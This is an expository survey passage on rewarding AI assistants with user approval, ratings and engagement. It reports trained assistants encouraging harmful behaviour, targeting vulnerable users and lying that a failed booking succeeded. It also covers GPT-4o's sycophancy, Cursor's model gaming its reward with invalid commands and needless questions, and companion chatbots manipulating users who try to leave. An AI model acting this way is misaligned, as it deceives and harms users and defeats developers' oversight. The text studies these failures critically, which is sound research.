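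Simulated users are also much more polite than customers. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, 49% of messages from a user simulated by GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3% of messages from people. People were more likely to accuse the assistant of being ridiculous, while simulated users tended to change their approach without complaining. A judge that infers satisfaction from simulated users' messages therefore has few complaints to use as evidence.

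Raters also have trouble penalizing an assistant for agreeing too readily. Someone who asks an assistant to confirm a mistaken belief can't recognize the confirmation as a mistake, and neither can a simulated user told to hold the same belief. A judge with the correct answer could mark the response down.

Satisfaction ratings are also influenced by things unrelated to the conversation's quality. Anxious and sceptical customers in the GAUGE simulations had the same success rate, but their satisfaction differed by 1.2 points out of 7, so a satisfaction score partly depends on who the user is. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured assistants from its own family by 0.75 points relative to GPT-5.5's scores. Dou and colleagues found no such favouritism in the five models they tested as raters, so developers need to check for it in the judge they use.

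### Developers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge even a benefit as concrete as time saved. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. On those tasks, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude models.

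Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers were judging time rather than satisfaction, but rating an assistant's helpfulness involves the same difficulty. A person who completes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so they have to imagine the comparison. Becker and colleagues point out that their result came from experienced people working on projects they knew very well, and that it doesn't show AI is unhelpful elsewhere.

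METR (2026) began a follow-up experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. For ten programmers from the original study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new programmers, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task. METR thinks AI probably speeds up these programmers more now than it did in early 2025.

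So the 19% slowdown shouldn't be taken to describe current tools, but it is still evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. That evidence is thin, since METR (2026) reported in a later survey that it knew of only one study comparing people's own estimates with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, which was the trial with 16 programmers.

METR's survey asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work between February and April 2026. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can increase more than value when, for example, someone uses AI to build a dashboard in a tenth of the time, but the dashboard wasn't worth building without AI. Of all the groups, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added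 value. METR leans weakly towards thinking that knowing about the earlier trial made its staff more accurate, though it may have made them too cautious. People's answers depended on the question and on what they had read, and satisfaction ratings are open to the same influences.

### A simulated user's score in practice

Kim and colleagues built a system that uses satisfaction as a signal in a setting where no program could check the result. In Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ProPerSim*, a simulated person goes through a day at home while an assistant observes what they are doing. At regular intervals, the assistant decides whether to make a suggestion, such as a book to read over coffee. The simulated person then scores it:

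$$\mathrm{Score}_t=\mathcal{E}(P,\,r,\,A_t,\,R_t,\,S_t)$$

Here *P* is the person's character, *r* is a set of scoring rules adapted to that character, *A_t* is what they are doing, *R_t* is the suggestion, and *S_t* is a memory of the day so far. 𝓔 is a language model that applies the rules by answering yes or no to four questions: whether the suggestion suits the person's tastes, comes at a good time, arrives neither too often nor too rarely, and is clear, polite and respectful of privacy. The score is the number of yeses. If a person who enjoys reading gets a suitable book recommendation at the right moment, but has already had too many suggestions that day, the score is 3 out of 4.

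The researchers started with ten possible criteria and asked 353 people which ones mattered. They dropped two that fewer than half considered necessary and grouped the rest into the four questions. They had first tried scoring each question on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, but the ratings were inconsistent.

The assistant learned from these scores, and its average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 across 32 simulated people. Three graduate students reviewed the scores along with the reasons given for them and judged 90.54% to be reasonable. This is weaker evidence than if they had arrived at the same scores independently, because a plausible explanation makes a score easier to accept. The same scorer also supplied the training signal and measured the improvement, and a real person with those tastes might have rated the suggestions differently.

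Even so, the four questions are more informative than a single satisfaction score. Each is about something the person can judge, and when the total is low, the individual answers show what went wrong. But none of the questions covers whether the person read the book or was glad they had.

### The case for asking

People can rate any conversation, including the many that have no answer key. Dou and colleagues let participants write about their own topics, such as a grandmother's biscuit recipe. Each participant could judge whether the result was the piece they wanted to write, which no reference text could establish.

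Ratings can also reflect things that a check on the result ignores. Zhou and colleagues' survey had a separate answer for when company policy ruled out the request and the assistant explained this correctly. Participants gave almost the same scores for efficiency and overall quality whether a conversation passed or failed the check. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what people care about. Bodhwani and colleagues report the strongest evidence against satisfaction as a measure of success, but they still consider it a valid measure of the user's experience and recommend using it alongside a check on the result.

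Ratings miss some of the experience, including much of the effort that Imai and colleagues measured. METR still considers surveys worth running because they are cheap and can cover things that are hard to measure any other way.

Some disagreement between users' ratings may reflect their different aims rather than error. Two people writing about the same topic with the same assistant may want different things from it, so one person's low rating can be as accurate as the other's high rating. Averaging their ratings gives a steadier score for the assistant but removes information about what each person wanted.

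## What does an assistant learn when approval is its reward?

A developer who uses satisfaction ratings only to compare finished assistants may pick the wrong one if the raters make mistakes. Using the ratings as a reward is riskier, because training then reinforces whatever the raters mistakenly liked. The best-known result is *sycophancy*, telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. Some trained assistants have gone further and lied to their users.

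### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' ratings in four settings. Before this training, the model behaved well in almost all of their test conversations.

| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
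| Therapy | A user badly wants to keep drinking, gambling or stealing | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
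| Politics | A user's question reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. A reply's score was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If it gave a 60% chance to an 8 and a 40% chance to a 9, the reply scored 8.4. A conversation's reward was the average score of its replies.

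Real users mostly give a thumbs up, a thumbs down, or no rating. To imitate this, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. In most runs they sampled 160 conversations per setting at each step, which gives ten good examples and ten bad ones. They updated the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method similar to DPO that learns from single examples marked good or bad instead of from pairs. They repeated the process with each updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

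Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy and replacing it when she won. The trained assistant called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Problematic behaviour also increased in another model family, Gemma-2, including its 27-billion-parameter version.

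### When only 2% of users reward harm

Few real people would give that advice the highest rating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many who know they have a problem would rate a hard truth above encouragement, so they split the therapy users into two groups using background notes that came with each conversation. Users whose notes implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those whose notes implied that they made their own decisions rewarded good advice.

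Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them while treating everyone else appropriately. The researchers' selection of examples may have made this easier to learn. Of 160 conversations, about three would involve a vulnerable user. If those users gave the highest ratings, their conversations would make up three of the ten good examples.

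The assistant could learn to target vulnerable users without a description of their character. In another test, the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster from these notes than from notes about gullibility. When the researchers removed every difference from the opening messages, the assistant had to work out who was vulnerable from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

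Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. An assistant usually knows nothing about the person who will grade its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user who talks about their life before rating an answer gives the assistant much more information to exploit.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but it sometimes taught the model subtler manipulation, such as talking users out of a booking instead of lying about it.

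These results came from simulated users whose ratings were designed to be exploitable, and from a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it would. The assistant replied only once or twice in each conversation. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm, though the researchers expect that better training methods would change this.

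### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a milder form of the problem with real users. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

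A longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

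Before the release, tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

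The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on what users liked, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. The expert testers' impressions came closer to an independent measure, but OpenAI discounted them. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no figures for the effect of each, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

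OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would help with flattery that people tire of, but not with flattery they keep enjoying.

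OpenAI still described the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That seems right, and it suggests treating the two buttons differently. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish a correct answer from one that was only pleasant. A conversation that gets a thumbs-down is worth reading, though the assistant may not be at fault. In the booking experiment, simulated users tended to give bad ratings to an assistant that honestly reported an error, so training on those ratings punished honesty.

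### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, gives more detailed measurements of training on users' reactions. The researchers used the heart-shaped "love" reaction that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot, which only about 0.1% of messages get. They chose it partly because it correlated with users returning. When the share of a new user's messages that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

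Researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, each with a reward that gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
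|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was an increase from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. Over the same number of messages, the assistant sent roughly 2,080 more replies containing "bye".

People tend to give a heart at the end of a good conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The hearts were for the conversation rather than the goodbye, but the reward model learned the association, and training made the assistant say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the assistant said goodbye each time. This reward pushed the assistant to end conversations early, whereas a reward for long chats would push it to prolong them.

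The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Many people may not miss a closing offer such as "How can I help you further?" But in one of the researchers' examples, the reply that scored higher for hearts was the one that didn't ask an unhappy user what was on their mind.

Before this training, the reward model had seemed reliable. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a strong correlation under ordinary behaviour didn't show what would happen once the proxy became the training target. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, which matters if developers want hearts to stand for good answers in general.

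Average reply length changed by only 1 or 2%, although this kind of training often makes replies longer. The researchers had checked beforehand that the reward model's scores depended little on length. Developers can therefore test before training whether a reward model favors padding. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

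Han and colleagues consider the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. They saw no repeated goodbyes in it, but its rate of goodbyes was still nearly three times the original. They write in the paper's summary that training kept the model helpful and safe, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness for the version that gained 28% more hearts.

### Live feedback from programmers

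Programmers may be harder to win over with flattery, because they can run the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, the company behind the code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects reactions to the current version, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests and releases the result. In an A/B test, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut delays by 10.3%.

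Cursor's assistant, Composer, works by issuing commands, such as one to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as bad.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from its edits and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. Asking even a useless question then scores better on average than making an edit that has less than an even chance of being kept. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. M R and colleagues had to train their assistant to ask good questions, but Cursor's experience shows that an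 assistant can also learn to ask more questions to avoid penalties.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users who need working code are less forgiving, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but it is hard to make a reward that does. Both of Composer's tricks exploited how Cursor turned reactions into scores, without fooling a programmer. Users of the flattering GPT-4o had no way to check its answers comparable to running code.

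### What agreement does to the user

Rewarding people's approval would discourage flattery if people disliked it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how people rate flattery and how it affects them. They first found that 11 leading models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against all of these posters, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

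In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic model, which approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half to one that didn't. Those with the sycophantic model rated themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report, in an earlier version of the study, that people rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality and that its replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

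The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may well have been in the right. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologized. The other two experiments avoided the ambiguity by using disputes in which Reddit users had agreed that the person was wrong. The effects were larger there, but participants only imagined being that person. Making the reply warmer or more neutral did not significantly change their judgment of the conflict, nor did telling them that it came from a human.

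Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. Their AI also flattered people and favoured arguments for the choice they were already leaning towards, but its advice still made decisions less polarized on balance, because the information in it outweighed the flattery. More sycophantic advice reduced polarization less, and participants didn't prefer it.

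The two studies reached different conclusions about whether people like sycophancy, which determines whether an approval reward would teach it. The subject of the conversation may explain part of the difference. Someone making a practical decision has a reason to want good information, while someone asking whether they treated a friend badly also wants to feel like a good person. If this explanation is right, rewarding approval is most dangerous in conversations about the user's own conduct, but neither study tested this directly.

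An assistant can also mislead people without complimenting them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers an assistant that picks examples to fit what the user already believes. Suppose someone is trying to find the rule behind some number sequences. They think there is a 20% chance that it is "even numbers going up by two" and an 80% chance that it is the correct rule, "any rising numbers". They ask for an example and get 8, 10, 12. If they consider that sequence ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, their confidence in the wrong answer rises to 71%. A second example like it raises their confidence to 96%.

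This person reasoned correctly but wrongly assumed that their examples were typical. In the accompanying experiment, people shown randomly chosen number sequences saw some that fitted the true rule but not their guess. People shown examples chosen to fit their guess became more certain but got no closer to the truth. A conversation like this can feel productive, so the user might rate it highly.

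*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI over several weeks. The AI consistently made them feel good in the moment, but the researchers found no increase in their intellectual humility or their connection with the people in their lives.

### Rating the advice after acting on it

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, once the user knows how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate that delay so that developers don't have to wait for real outcomes. Their shopping example works as follows:

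1. A simulated shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three models. The chatbot can see each model's features, but the shopper can't.
2. The shopper decides which one to buy, if any.
3. Another language model simulates the outcome. The shopper might learn, for example, that the new television isn't 8K.
4. The simulated shopper compares this experience with one based on a different answer from the chatbot and picks the better of the two.
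5. PPO or DPO trains the chatbot on these choices.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the chatbot on ratings given after step 2, before the shopper knew the outcome. The difference between the two ratings comes down to whose beliefs they depend on:

$$V_{\mathrm{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]\qquad V_{\mathrm{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

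Here *s* is the state of the world, such as which televisions are 8K, and *z* is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. *EU* is the shopper's expected benefit, given what they do next. The immediate rating averages over *b*, the shopper's beliefs about the world, and the hindsight rating averages over *P^W*, the probabilities used by the model that simulates the outcome. A chatbot that falsely describes a television as 8K changes *b* and so raises the immediate rating. The false claim can't change *P^W* as long as developers keep the conversation out of the simulating model's instructions.

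The researchers checked the results with a measure of true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $1,800 for a television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,440 scores 0.8.

A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained with PPO on immediate ratings got an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With a utility that low, at least 71% of shoppers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Training on hindsight ratings gave an average rating of only 0.41 but a true utility of 0.18. The simulated outcomes didn't need to be very accurate, since true utility was still 0.12 when the researchers used the small chatbot's own model to simulate them.

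They then had 200 people use Llama-3-8B chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Each chatbot had been trained with DPO on one of the two kinds of rating. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret |
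|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they learned the outcome. A developer who asked for ratings only at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to choose the honest one. The honest chatbot's advantage was clear in this test, but the conversations were narrow. Participants chose from fixed questions and got prepared answers, and each decision depended on whether the product met a single requirement.

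Hindsight training on shopping also slightly reduced sycophancy in other settings. In a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the score was 0.685 before training, 0.667 after hindsight training, and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings.

The method can also miss some failures. In the study with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing new before rating the chatbot again. Their true utility was 0 whether they had wisely declined three unsuitable televisions or the chatbot had talked them out of a good one. For the same reason, a hindsight rating could fail to catch the assistant that learned to discourage users from booking a trip instead of admitting that the booking had failed.

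A simulation also has to end at some point, which leaves out later effects. Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, effects after ten steps can still make up 31% of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated long-term consequences. It also can't reveal a problem that the simulating model has no information about, such as a television that tends to fail after a year.

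Hindsight works best when the outcome settles a question of fact, such as a television's resolution, but the participants in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment wanted advice about a quarrel. To give them hindsight, a simulator would have to predict from only one side's account how the other person would react to not getting an apology.

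## Is a longer conversation a good sign?

Developers can measure *engagement*, or how much people use an assistant, from usage logs alone, whereas satisfaction ratings depend on someone giving an opinion. They can count the messages in a conversation, the minutes it lasted and the days on which the user came back. Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising also care about *retention*, the share of users who return after a given number of days. But a long conversation can mean that things went well or badly.

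### Why conversations get longer

Suppose two people ask an assistant about a rental contract, and each conversation runs to 20 turns. One person gets a clear answer about subletting and goes on to ask about deposits, repairs and notice periods. The other spends 15 turns explaining that the assistant is using the wrong country's law. A reward for length scores both conversations the same, and it would have scored the second one lower if the assistant had used the right law from the start.

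| Why the conversation got longer | Who starts the extra turns | Does the result improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The user, with new questions | Yes |
| Enjoyment | Usually the user | There may be no result to improve |
| Repeated repair | The user, with corrections | Only up to what the user first asked for |
| Padding | Nobody, because the replies get longer rather than more numerous | No |
| A hook at the end of a reply | The assistant, with a teaser or an offer | Rarely |

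Who starts the extra turns helps distinguish a curious user from one the assistant is keeping in the conversation. But the assistant also starts turns when it asks clarifying questions, and M R and colleagues showed how much these can improve a result. The user's answer to a good question changes what the assistant delivers, while a hook only prolongs the conversation. An improved result doesn't always justify the extra turns either, since 15 turns of corrections may end in a correct answer that the user should have had at the start.

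A developer could apply both tests to a transcript. An LLM judge could mark each user message as a new request, a correction or a response to something the assistant raised. The developer could also check after each turn whether the result had improved, as Shen and colleagues did with travel plans. When someone is chatting for company, there is no result to check, so the developer would have to look for signs that the user was trying to leave, or ask them later whether they were glad they stayed.

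The engagement rewards that developers have tried are much cruder than this.

### Rewarding replies that get an answer

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company used its users' behaviour to choose the chatbot's replies. Paying people to rank replies was slow and expensive, so the researchers took their labels from the logs. Reply *i* got the label

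$$y_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the user sent at least } K \text{ more messages}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With *K* set to 1, a reply counts as good if the user wrote anything after it, so only the last reply in each conversation counts as bad. Setting *K* to 2, which counts the last two replies as bad, worked better.

A small reward model, based on GPT-2, learned to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. The chatbot itself was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers had tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. At each turn it drew *N* candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score:

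$$r_i=\underset{r\in\{r_i^1,\dots,r_i^N\}}{\arg\max}\;R(r)$$

The researchers mostly set *N* to 4. They never updated the chatbot, but choosing the best of several replies still optimizes for the proxy, and choosing from more replies optimizes for it more strongly. Going from 4 replies to 16 made conversations another 13.6% longer and took four times as much computation.

In a test on live users, one group got the selected replies and another got ordinary replies. With 12 million training examples, the selected replies made conversations 51% longer. The paper's summary reports gains of up to 70% in mean conversation length, translating into a rise of more than 30% in retention, but the experiments described in detail show gains in length of only up to 54%.

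The label doesn't depend on why the user stopped or wrote again. A good reply gets a 0 if the user stops because it settled the matter or because it's time for dinner. A reply gets a 1 if the user writes again because it broke off at an exciting moment, made a mistake they wanted to correct, or insulted them. On an entertainment app, many of the replies that keep people writing are probably just entertaining, but the reward model would learn any of these patterns that were common in the logs.

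Irvine and colleagues also tried a different label, counting a reply as good if the user had not pressed the button that makes Chai's chatbot rewrite it. They trained one reward model on each label and a third on both together. They then used each model to choose the replies for a separate group of new users and followed the groups for 30 days. The table shows the change compared with using no reward model.

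| A reply counts as good if the user | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Did not ask for a rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most increased retention least. Avoiding replies that users reject barely lengthened conversations, but it increased the number of users still there a month later by twice as much. The retention figures have a margin of error of about ±4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the first two labels is probably real, but the gap between the last two may not be. The results also undercut the claim in the paper's summary that longer conversations translate into retention, because the group with the 30% gain in retention had conversations only 17% longer.

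Training the reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply at least three stars out of four raised conversation length by 9.8%, while training it to predict four stars raised it by only 1.2%. The researchers conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking out the best ones. This is consistent with OpenAI's thumbs ratings, where a thumbs-down was more informative than a thumbs-up.

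Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to the reply. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

Retention looks like the better of the two measures, since a person who comes back has had time to decide whether the last conversation was worthwhile. But people also return to things they wish they could stop using. Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the measure companies often want to raise, and did not test whether the extra users were better off.

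### Long sessions or frequent visits

Microsoft ran a chatbot called Zo from 2016 to 2019. It played a 21-year-old woman and was meant to entertain people, and its developers wanted to learn how to increase engagement. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) analysed the complete logs of 2,000 of Zo's roughly one million users. At least three judges read each person's log and agreed on the main reason that person talked to Zo. About a quarter had tried it briefly and lost interest. The table shows some of the other groups.

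| Main reason for using Zo | Share of interested users | Exchanges per session | Sessions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and other fixed skills | 11.9% | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Conversation | 31.2% | 17.7 | 4.0 |
| Trolling | 16.1% | 18.9 | 4.7 |
| Friendship | 5.1% | 22.8 | 12.2 |
| Playing at having a girlfriend | 2.1% | 40.4 | 10.2 |

Trolls, who tried to make Zo say something offensive to embarrass Microsoft, had slightly longer sessions than people who simply wanted to talk, and slightly more sessions in total. In one attack, more than 900 trolls sent Zo almost 200,000 messages over about a week. Some other users who did little but swear at Zo also used it more than average. A reward based on engagement would have counted all of this as success.

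Brinkman and Grudin found that the tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and that the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. A developer who rewards long conversations could therefore end up with fewer conversations, and the researchers ask whether shorter conversations might keep people as users for longer.

This pattern may be partly arithmetic. Someone who visited once for two hours has a very high average session length, which someone who visited 30 times is unlikely to match. The tenth of people with the longest average sessions will therefore include many who came only once or twice. The averages by motive also show the opposite pattern, since people looking for friendship or a girlfriend had both long sessions and many of them.

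Another possible explanation is that Zo remembered almost nothing from one day to the next, so people who had confided in it at length came back to find that it had forgotten. A chatbot with a good memory might not lose those users. Brinkman and Grudin say that their data can't settle the question, because nobody assigned users to long or short sessions. Still, the logs and Chai's experiment both show that a developer can't assume that longer conversations bring people back.

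### Keeping people who want to leave

If the reward depends on the user writing again, a chatbot can gain the most reward when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the data, and in more than half of very long ones.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers read the chatbots' responses and looked for attempts to make the user stay. In some, the chatbot said it was too soon to leave or suggested that the user was about to miss something. In others, it implied that leaving would hurt it, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

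| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the exception, which shows that a companion app can let people leave. The test can't show why the other chatbots behaved as they did. De Freitas and colleagues point out that these companies earn more when people stay longer, but a chatbot that has learned from romantic fiction might produce the same lines without anyone rewarding it for longer conversations. Chai had published a method for rewarding engagement, yet its chatbots were the least manipulative of the five.

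To test whether such messages work, the researchers had 1,161 adults spend 15 minutes talking to a companion built on GPT-4 and then send a goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages from the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Response to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
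| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

Every manipulative message kept people longer than the polite farewell, and the researchers reported increases of up to 14 times. Participants also rated how they had felt when the message arrived, and enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" hook. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other manipulative messages, because they wrote back to object.

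The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, the user said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the user was polite about it, as if talking to a person whose feelings mattered. Under a label like Chai's, all of these messages would count as evidence of a good reply, whereas a developer who counted turns after a goodbye separately would treat them as evidence of a bad one.

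Participants knew they were in a paid study and met the companion only once, so the size of the effect may be quite different when people use such an app on their own phones. In another experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app and to complain about it to others. As in Chai's data, a message that lengthens today's conversation may make a later one less likely, but a reward computed at the end of the conversation counts only the added length.

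### What a chatbot gains by misleading people

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how an emotional support chatbot would behave if it earned money only from engagement. Each user either needs support or is fine, but doesn't know which. The chatbot knows, and tells each user one or the other. Users continue the conversation only if they think the chance that they need support is at least *x*. Before the chatbot says anything, they put that chance at *p*, which is lower than *x*, so without a message they would all leave.

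The chatbot does best by telling everyone who needs support that they do, and also telling some of the people who are fine that they need it. The share of those people it misleads is

$$\tau_G=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-x}{x}$$

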